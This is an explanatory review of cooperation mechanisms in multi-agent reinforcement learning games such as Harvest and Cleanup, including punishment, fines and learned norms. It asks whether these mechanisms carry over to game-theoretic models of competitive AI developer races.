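# Cooperation mechanisms from multi-agent reinforcement learning and whether they carry over to AI developer races

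## The two games, the learning agents and the developer race

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. The agents are computer programs, usually small neural networks, and the environments are simple video games. Researchers use these games to study an old problem in the social sciences. People who share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation system can each gain by taking more or contributing less, but if they all do so, they ruin the resource. Agents trained only on their own reward tend to do the same. Researchers have changed this outcome by adding features such as punishment, reputation, an aversion to unequal rewards, rewards for influencing others, and contracts.

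Companies and governments that compete to build advanced AI may face the same kind of problem. Working carefully on safety takes time, and a developer that takes that time may fall behind one that does not. Whether the features that help simulated agents cooperate have a counterpart among developers depends on how the agents learn, what the games reward, and what the agents do without that help.

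### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, many thousands of times over. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent observes. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, write that sum as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

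A *Markov game* is the same arrangement with several agents. At each step the game is in some state (the positions of the apples and agents). Each agent sees part of that state and picks an action. The state and all the actions together determine the odds of each possible next state and the reward each agent gets. "Markov" means that, given the current state and actions, earlier play doesn't affect those odds.

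One widely used learning method, Q-learning, works as follows. The agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the long-run reward it will collect if it takes action a on observing o. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the new observation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next, and α sets the size of the correction. If an action turns out better than estimated, its estimate goes up and the agent takes that action more often.

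The formula has no term for the other agents, so a self-interested learner of this type treats them as part of its surroundings and does not reason about how they learn. It cannot bargain or make promises. When it strips an orchard bare, it is repeating actions that earned reward before.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to games played over time

The simplest model of the conflict between individual and group is the Prisoner's Dilemma. As Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues tell it in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, both serve two. Counting each year in prison as −1, and calling silence "cooperate" and testimony "defect", the payoffs are these (the row player's first):

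| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting saves a suspect a year whatever the other suspect does. But if both defect, each gets −2 instead of the −1 they would have had by both cooperating.

Game theorists name the four payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation, here −1), P (the punishment for mutual defection, −2), S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector, −3) and T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator, 0). A two-player game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of two further conditions, greed or fear, holds. *Greed* (T > R) means a player gets more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. *Fear* (P > S) means a player does better to defect if the other player is going to defect.

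The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, compare it with two milder games. Chicken has greed without fear, because each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but should give way if the other stands firm. Stag Hunt has fear without greed, because two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who suspects that the other will go after a hare should do the same. A trustworthy assurance that the other side will cooperate is therefore enough to secure cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but it does not remove the temptation to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

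All three games reduce cooperation to a single choice, but fishing with restraint takes a whole season of small decisions, and a newcomer has to learn how to do it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of single actions. Its sequential social dilemma is a Markov game, played over many steps, in which some policies count as cooperating, others count as defecting, and their long-run rewards satisfy the inequalities above. To find the rewards, the researchers train policies of both kinds, play them against one another many times and average the scores.

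The researchers tested this on two games they designed. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can hit each other with a beam that temporarily removes the target from play. The agents learned to coexist peacefully when apples were plentiful and to shoot when they were scarce. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and earn more if both are near the prey when it is caught. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack because they were better at learning the harder behaviour in each game, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. The same change can therefore reduce cooperation in one situation and increase it in another, even if both have the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

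With more than two players a table of payoffs becomes unwieldy, and researchers draw a *Schelling diagram* instead, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows k, the number of *other* players who cooperate. One curve, R_c[k], shows what a player earns by cooperating; the other, R_d[k], shows what the same player earns by defecting. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use these curves to define the dilemma for N players. In terms of k, their conditions are:

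1. Everyone cooperating pays a player more than everyone defecting: R_c[N−1] > R_d[0].
2. Everyone cooperating pays more than being the only cooperator: R_c[N−1] > R_c[0].
3. Fear, greed or both hold. Fear means R_d[k] > R_c[k] when few others cooperate, and greed means R_d[k] > R_c[k] when many do.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives the smallest diagram, since k can only be 0 or 1. The cooperation curve runs from −3 up to −1 and the defection curve from −2 up to 0. Defection lies above cooperation at both ends, so there is fear on the left and greed on the right. Yet the right end of the cooperation curve (−1) is higher than the left end of the defection curve (−2), so both players would gain by switching from defection to cooperation together. In a Stag Hunt the curves cross. Du and colleagues also use the diagram to find the *minimum viable coalition*, the smallest number of cooperators who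 each earn more than they would if everybody defected. The larger that number, the more coordination players generally need to escape the dilemma.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Most of the work on cooperation mechanisms uses two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents move around a grid. Each agent sees only a window around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

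Harvest is a commons game. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard returns to its initial state. The probability that an empty spot regrows an apple depends on how many apples are within two squares. At each step it is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two and 0.05 with three or more. A picked apple therefore takes about 20 steps on average to regrow in a dense patch and about 200 next to a single remaining apple. A patch that has lost its last apple stays bare until the episode ends. Agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, especially the last few in a patch, even though others may take them.

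Cleanup is a public-goods game. Apples grow in a field, but their growth slows as waste builds up in a river some distance away, and it stops when waste covers 40% of the water. Waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it reaches that threshold. (The appendix gives the growth probability as 0.125x, where x is the river's "saturation". Read literally, this would make apples grow faster as the river gets dirtier, but the main text clearly describes the opposite.) Each episode starts with the river just past the threshold, so nobody can eat until someone leaves the field to clean the river, and cleaning earns no reward.

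Both games also give every agent a fining beam. A hit costs the shooter 1 and the target 50.

In both games, selfish behaviour brings immediate rewards and the damage comes later, which makes the games hard for agents that learn from recent rewards. To check that the games are dilemmas as defined above, Hughes and colleagues made some agents cooperate and others defect. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward. The Cleanup diagram, as described in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), meets the first two conditions and shows greed, since an agent earns more by staying in the field than by joining four others who are cleaning the river.

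Later studies disagree about Harvest. In *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and other games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found fear but no greed in the open version of the orchard. One defector does great damage there by taking the last apple of a patch, but an agent does best to hold back when all the others do. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that defecting in Harvest pays more however many others cooperate. The most likely explanation is that each team trained its own "cooperate" and "defect" policies, and the payoff curves depend on which policies are used. If the first result is right, Harvest resembles a Stag Hunt, and assurance that others will hold back would help a lot, but if the second is right, it resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation requires changing the payoffs.

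### What self-interested learners do unaided

A single score cannot describe how a group is faring. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, therefore introduced four measures:

- *Efficiency* is the collective return, that is, the total reward of all agents in an episode, divided by the number of steps.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With Rᵢ for the total reward of agent i, it equals 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). Five agents with equal rewards score 1. If one of the five takes everything, the group scores 0.2.
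- *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady picking through 1,000 steps gives about 500, and an orchard stripped in the first 200 steps gives 100 or so.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play at a given step. It falls when agents knock one another out.

The peace measure applies because these experiments used a time-out beam instead of fines. A hit removes the target for 25 steps but doesn't directly reduce either side's reward. Apples also regrew more readily than in the later orchard, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the number of nearby apples rises. They still never regrew where there were no apples nearby.

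Perolat and colleagues first put a single agent on a small map. It learned to harvest at a pace the apples could sustain, and came close to the best possible policy. Agents trained this way can therefore learn to hold back when they get the later apples themselves.

The researchers then trained a group of agents together. At first the agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they bumped into. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was already close to the highest level it would reach. Over time the agents learned to head for the dense patches and not to use the beam, since they found no benefit in it. This first phase, which the researchers call "naïvety", lasted until about episode 900.

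The second phase they call "tragedy". By now each agent had become so good at finding and picking apples that the patches had no time to regrow. The stock collapsed in every episode, and at the worst point the orchard was empty roughly halfway through. The agents were then collecting fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had while acting at random. (Efficiency began to recover around episode 1,500, when the agents took to using the beam on each other.)

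Every agent had improved at its own task, and all of them ended up with less reward as a result. Learning did not correct this because the update rule reinforced picking. An agent that picks an apple gets a reward of 1 immediately. An agent that leaves it gets nothing now and probably nothing later, because a neighbour picks it. So each agent raises its estimate of the value of picking and learns from experience that waiting is not worthwhile.

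Guo and colleagues got much the same result when they trained self-interested learners in SocialJax with a newer algorithm, which suggests that the result isn't a quirk of the old one. In open Harvest, the agents reached an average return of 67, compared with 420 when all of them were trained on one shared reward. In Cleanup, they scored 0, compared with 970 with the shared reward. They scored 0 because the river starts out dirty and no agent ever learns to clean it.

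The trouble persists even with agents that can reason about it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, had eight large language models play variants of both games in which the agents also had to discover hidden rules. The models read a description of each step, chose an action and kept notes from one trial to the next, without training on the games. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, and the copies could not communicate. Every team exhausted the orchard in Harvest. In Cleanup, nearly every team left the cleaning to fewer and fewer members as the trials went on.

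The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, worked out that it should let apples regrow and kept its orchard alive for much longer than the others, but almost all of its copies gave up on the idea from the third trial on. One noted, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The numbers are rough because each model had only three random configurations, and playing without communication is a hard test. Still, the models reasoned their way to the same conclusion that simple learners reach by habit.

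A further experiment in the same study put five different models in one game, and the results differed between Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, so the apples kept growing but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, it soon stopped holding back, and the apples ran out as fast as they had in the weaker teams. One willing agent can supply a public good at a loss to itself, but it cannot protect a commons when four others keep taking.

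### The developer race

A developer race is a competition among companies or states to build the most capable AI first, in which taking care over safety slows a competitor down. The competitors are the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the governments that support or regulate them, above all those of the United States and China. Companies compete for customers, investment and researchers, and governments for economic and military advantage. Some competitors also expect that whoever first builds a system well ahead of the rest could keep the lead permanently, which would make second place worth little.

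A developer cooperates in such a race by accepting a cost or a delay that lowers the danger for everyone. Examples include testing a model thoroughly before release, guarding it against theft, postponing a training run until safeguards are ready, and keeping to a limit that rivals have also accepted. Most of these are forms of restraint, as in Harvest. Publishing safety research that competitors can use for free is closer to cleaning the river. A developer defects when it saves its time and money while others spend theirs.

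With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, two careful developers would get −1 each and two careless ones −2 each. If only one were careful, it would get −3 and its rival 0. These figures only illustrate the terms. Whether real developers face payoffs in that order is disputed, and not all formal models of races assume it.

The labels "cooperate" and "defect" are also cruder for a company than for a simulated agent. Leibo and colleagues could count how often a policy fired its beam and set a cut-off between cooperation and defection. Safety work also comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much testing counts as cooperating, and most of the evidence about how much a developer actually does is inside the company.

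## How the incentives of a race differ from those of a shared resource

In Harvest, an agent that picks too many apples gains a few at first, but later it has fewer to pick, and so does everyone else. A company that cuts corners in a developer race, by contrast, may win a prize that its rivals never get. Game theorists have built models of such races to work out when the prize leads developers to take more risk than is good for them as a group.

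### More teams, more information and closer rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. When μ is high, capability affects the result more than cutting corners does. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The "enmity" e runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

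Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a safe rival is worth se to it. But it also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

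up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. In a crowded race a team seldom wins anyway, so it loses little by making its own victory riskier.

If all capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close the two best teams are. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e measures how much worse a rival's safe win is than its own. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever se > Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay ahead.

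The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information both make the race more dangerous here, while less enmity makes it safer. At e = 0.5, the two-team risks fall to 0%, 19% and 23%. However, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

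### When unsafe development is a dilemma

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W steps in which developers can change their behavior from round to round. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. Both earn income b from the market along the way, and whoever finishes first takes a prize B, or half of it in a tie. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of suffering a disaster, in which it loses everything it has earned.

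If the prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, only the prize matters. Take as the unit what each of two safe developers earns per round, which is B/2W. The row player's payoffs are then:

| | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

An unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, so the safe one gets nothing. Two safe developers split the prize, as do two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair reaches it s times sooner, so they earn s times as much per round if no disaster strikes. If the probability of disaster is p, two safe developers do better on average than two unsafe ones when 1 > s(1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s.

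Han and colleagues model a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, to find out which behaviour spreads. Safe play has the advantage if it is risk dominant, meaning that it earns more on average than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. This requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The dilemma zone lies between these two values of p, where everyone would be better off safe but unsafe play spreads. For s = 1.5, it runs from 1/3 to 7/9. This matches the 0.33 and 0.78 in the paper, where unsafe developers take over a population of 100 at p = 0.6 and safe ones prevail at p = 0.9. Adding back the income and costs moves the boundaries only slightly, to 0.338 and 0.775, using the paper's values of b = 4, c = 1, W = 100 and B = 10,000 and assuming nobody detects unsafe work.

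Outside the zone, individual and group interests align. When the risk is below 1/3, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones even after allowing for disasters, so a rule that slows them down makes them worse off. Above 7/9, safe play spreads without help. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues conclude that only the middle zone needs governing, and they propose voluntary commitments. However, two developers who are already racing can remain unsafe even above 7/9, because a developer that turns safe while its rival stays unsafe gets 0 instead of s(1 − p).

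Within the zone, the game also changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt as p rises past 2/3. At p = 0.6, the payoffs are 1 for mutual safety, 1.2 for exploiting a safe rival, 0.6 for mutual racing and 0 for being exploited. At p = 0.7, the payoff for exploiting a safe rival is only 0.9, less than for mutual safety. Above p = 2/3, assurance that the rival will be safe could therefore be enough to sustain mutual safety.

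These results rest on strong simplifications. Every developer has the same speeds and risks, safety is all or nothing, and a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out the safe rival's earnings too, and found the same boundaries for a short race. This offers little reassurance, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. The model also leaves out harm to the public. If it were included, the harms of unsafe development would outweigh the benefits at much lower values of p.

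The lower boundary also depends on measuring payoffs per round. If developers run a single race and care about their total winnings, finishing sooner earns nothing extra, and s no longer appears in the table. The dilemma zone then covers risks from 0 to 2/3, and two unsafe developers never do better than two safe ones, however low the risk.

When the prize is distant, income from each round matters more than winning, and caution can spread even where unsafe work would earn developers more. In a short race, more competitors widen the dilemma zone, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and takes the prize. With N developers, the zone's upper boundary is 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers and s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.94.

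### Is a race like a commons?

The models differ on what a careless developer loses and who else loses with it. A race may differ from the two simulated games on the same two points.

| | Harvest | Cleanup | Developer race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What runs down** | The stock of apples | Clean water | The time left to make systems safe |
| **Who bears the loss** | Every agent | Every agent | The careless developer, all developers or everyone, depending on the model |
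| **Who gets the gains** | Any agent that picks | Any agent that picks | Possibly a single winner |
| **Whether damage can be undone** | A thin patch recovers, but a bare one stays bare until the reset | Yes, by cleaning | Not after a catastrophe |

Those who see a race as a commons point to the shared danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that everyone is exposed to a catastrophic risk, so a developer that wins by hurrying faces the same loss of control as its rivals. It adds that there may be no single winner if several developers build the technology at about the same time, or if spying and independent discoveries spread it. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that researchers have long used social dilemmas to describe both arms races and the overuse of common resources.

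*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model with something close to a regrowing stock. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they pause, safety knowledge catches up, much as a thin patch of apples recovers when agents leave it alone.

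The argument against comparing AI races to a shared resource starts with the commercial prize that labs compete for. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for developing too fast. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, as in a commons, and each lab also wants to beat the others to the prize. In Gan's example, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%.

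Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of that gap in risk. The share depends on which cause is removed first, and the contest's average share over both orders is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario. He also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, which means the contest accounts for whatever part of that half the model's other forces don't explain.

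Researchers also disagree about how much a shared danger restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that harms every player equally, however large, does not affect any player's choice between waiting and deploying. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out permanent racing, because a leader that slows down reduces the danger it faces. The answer depends on whether one developer's restraint makes the world safer or only lets a rival take its place. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so that lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them would. A lone developer that holds back is therefore more like the one restrained agent in Harvest than the one willing cleaner in Cleanup.

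Much therefore depends on how much better off the winner is than the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents this gap with a number, W, so that a safe winner receives 1 and a safe loser receives 1 − W. W plays the same role as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When W is near 0, everyone can benefit and the shared danger matters most, but when it is near 1, the developers are competing for something only one side can have.

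Whether racing serves a developer's own interest is also disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which racing is always the better choice, then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing is dangerous to the racer, that its benefits may be smaller than advocates think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

### What a finish line does to a threat

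In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, nobody has a reason to cooperate. Repetition can supply one, because a player can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other defects. With the payoffs from the previous section (−1 each for cooperating, −2 each for defecting, 0 for exploiting a cooperator), suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ. Cooperating throughout gives an expected total of −1/(1 − δ). Defecting now gives 0 in this round and −2 in every later one, or −2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

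−1 ≥ −2δ, so δ ≥ 0.5.

A player who defects gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the player can expect one more round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain. At δ = 0.9, the player can expect nine more, so the expected loss is nine times the gain and the threat is strong.

The threshold of 0.5 comes from these payoffs. In general it is (T − R)/(T − P), the gain from one defection divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual defection. If the developers in Han and colleagues' model ran a series of complete races, the threshold at s = 1.5 would be 0.33 for p = 0.6 and 0.89 for p = 0.4, because a longer future is needed to discourage unsafe work when that work is less dangerous.

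If both players know which round is the last, no threat of later punishment works in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Making the last round uncertain can prevent this. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, two companies race for at least five rounds, after which each round is the last with probability 0.2. There is always at least an 80% chance of another round in which a company could be punished for defecting.

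A race that developers expect to finish soon is different, because the chance of another round falls as they get closer to the goal. Once that chance drops below 0.5 and stays there, the threat stops working in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If the players can foresee that point, cooperation unravels from there back to the first round, even if another round was almost certain early on. Cooperation in a Stag Hunt doesn't unravel this way, because a player who expects cooperation wants to cooperate even in the last round.

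In many repeated games, a player does well by cooperating first and then copying its rival's previous move. For an AI developer, this means starting out safe and then doing whatever its rival did last. But Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) report in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that adding this strategy to their model of a short race doesn't make the race safer. The unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round, and matching its speed afterwards doesn't close the gap.

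Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result by modeling a race with no finish line. Firms earn profits continuously, and the race can go on forever unless disaster ends it. The threat of racing then sustains permanent restraint if restraint pays each firm at least as much as mutual racing. Even so, in the middle range of risk, both restraint and racing are stable outcomes. In one example, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races straight away, so it races.

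Visibility helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond. It often did harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams chose their safety once and could not respond to a rival later. A leader in that model took more risk when it saw a rival close behind, although it could choose full safety when it saw that it was far enough ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a rival's progress stays hidden for a time L and safe development advances at a fraction g of full racing speed, a cheating firm builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone reacts. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed development. In the middle range, restraint can become impossible to sustain if the delay is too long.

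### Six conditions for transfer

The simulated games have six features that a developer race may lack. A mechanism that works in Harvest or Cleanup may depend on one or more of them.

1. *Many repetitions with a reset.* Agents ruin the orchard many times while they learn, and each new episode gives them a full one. Developers release models repeatedly and can learn from small accidents, but not from a catastrophe or a permanent defeat.

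2. *Conduct that others can see in time.* An agent can watch a neighbour strip a patch and respond within a few steps. A developer may find out about a rival's shortcuts only when the product appears, or never.

3. *A penalty that is cheap to use and does not end the game.* The fining beam costs the shooter far less than the target, and play goes on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the punishment for racing is more racing, which exposes the punisher to the same disaster. When Han and colleagues (in the 2020 paper) added punishments and rewards to their race, the developer handing them out lost some of its own speed.

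4. *Few, stable players of similar power.* Five agents with the same abilities share the orchard for a whole episode, so each can hurt the others and has to live with them. A race may have only a few leaders, but new ones can enter and one may pull away. Similar power also has a cost in a race: it makes retaliation credible, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is when rivals are close that the leader takes the most risk.

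5. *Gains that can be transferred.* Apples turn into points, and an experimenter can move points from one agent to another. A lasting strategic lead is harder to share. Clifton describes a way around this for indivisible stakes: two countries disputing a territory could award it by a lottery that gives each its chance of winning a war, and so avoid the cost of fighting. For that, they would have to agree on the odds, and the loser would have to accept the result.

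6. *Motives a designer can set.* A researcher can make an agent dislike inequality by adding a term to its reward. Governments can fine or subsidise a company, and its founders can write a mission into its charter, but nobody can install a motive in a company and train it until its behaviour changes.

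## Punishing and excluding rivals

In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, the orchard began to recover from its collapse around episode 1,500, once the agents had learned to use the time-out beam, which removes any agent it hits from play for 25 steps.

### How the time-out beam saved the orchard

The agents first fired on each other when apples were scarce. An agent that removed a neighbour could eat the neighbour's share of the apples, so firing brought more reward. With further training, the agents fired even when apples were more plentiful, and the peace measure kept falling. Efficiency and sustainability rose over the same period, ending slightly above their levels before the collapse.

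The apples lasted because fewer agents were picking at any one time. For example, if each of twelve agents is hit ten times in a 1,000-step episode and misses 250 steps as a result, an average of nine agents are picking at once. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents frequently ran out of apples before the episode ended.

An agent gained by hitting any neighbour that was about to take its apples, whether or not that neighbour had been greedy. The neighbour therefore had no reason to pick less, and no agent had to learn restraint.

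In another run, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and, with that area to itself, to pick the apples slowly enough for them to regrow. It collected more apples than the other eleven, which stripped the rest of the map.

When every agent could fire, the results depended on how easy territory was to defend. The researchers divided the map into four regions and varied the walls around them. If each region had a single entrance, the first agent that learned to guard an entrance took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but not if one region was richer than the rest. When regions had several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

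Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram for the choice between firing and not firing. Late in training, an agent that fired earned more than one that didn't, however many others were firing. Self-interest therefore leads every agent to fire, although the average return was highest when seven agents did not.

Agents can therefore use the same beam to punish rivals or to seize resources. They are punishing if they fire only at those who overpick, because a player can then avoid being hit by holding back. They are seizing if they fire at anyone who has something worth taking. Seizure can also preserve a commons, as the lone armed agent did in its territory, but it gives rivals no reason to behave better and leaves most of the gains with whoever is armed. A measure that slows a competing AI developer can serve either purpose.

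### Who pays for a fine?

The fining beam in the later version of Harvest deducts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. It doesn't remove any pickers, so it can save the orchard only by changing their behavior.

Suppose an agent fines a neighbour for taking the last apple of a patch, and the neighbour stops doing so. The patch then yields four more apples, which the five agents share equally. The punisher gives up the equivalent of 1 apple to impose the fine and gets back 0.8, while each of the others gets 0.8 for nothing. Each agent therefore gains if another imposes the fine, but loses 0.2 by imposing it itself. Leaving others to punish defectors for this reason is called second-order free-riding.

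Agents that learn by trial and error also have trouble learning to punish, because they lose reward as soon as they fire, while the extra apples come later and depend on many things besides the fine. An envious agent may accept this loss to fine those ahead of it because it dislikes being behind, but a self-interested agent has no such motive.

One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes a way to limit this regress, in which everyone pays into a fund for punishment before play begins. Anyone who hasn't paid can then be identified before any player defects. A regulator funded by taxes works in much the same way.

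Their own experiment used a different solution, rewarding agents who punished defectors. Five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, ten rounds to an episode, for 2,000 episodes. After each round, agents could punish, which reduced the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. The bonus for punishing a defector was 7 in one version, which left the punisher 3 worse off overall, and 12 in the other, which left the punisher 2 better off.

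Every population learned to cooperate under the larger bonus, but none did under the smaller one, even when agents could choose partners with good reputations. Partner choice had been expected to make punishing worthwhile. The defector lost only 3 points, so at least 9 of the 12 points had to come from outside the group.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied who did the punishing. When only an agent's partner could punish it, agents began by punishing cooperators as well as defectors. After about episode 140 they learned to single out defectors, and cooperation spread quickly from about episode 350. When bystanders did the punishing, more agents ended up cooperating, but some bystanders kept punishing cooperators, and the pair lost 13 points each time. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation had spread too early for all the bystanders to get enough practice punishing defectors. Allowing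 both kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation but the lowest total reward, so a high rate of cooperation does not by itself show that a system of punishment is worthwhile.

### Learning what the group punishes

In that experiment the programmers decided who deserved punishment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built an agent that works this out by watching whom the others punish. It does so as follows:

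1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, it can fire or hold its fire. A public record stores what it saw and what it did.

2. Each agent trains a separate neural network, called a classifier, on this record. Given a view of another agent, the classifier estimates the probability Ψ that a member of the group would fire. Its error is −log Ψ if the agent in the record fired and −log(1 − Ψ) if it did not, so confident mistakes count the most.

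3. An agent that fires when Ψ is at least 0.5 receives a bonus, α. If it fires when Ψ is lower, it pays a penalty, β, which was twice as large as the bonus in the main experiments. Holding fire has no effect on this part of the reward.

4. The agent learns to maximise its reward from the game plus this intrinsic reward. It therefore learns to punish what the group punishes, and to avoid doing those things itself.

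At first the agents fire roughly at random. If they hit agents showing one behaviour slightly more often than others, their classifiers learn the difference. The bonus then leads more agents to fire at those who behave that way, which strengthens the pattern.

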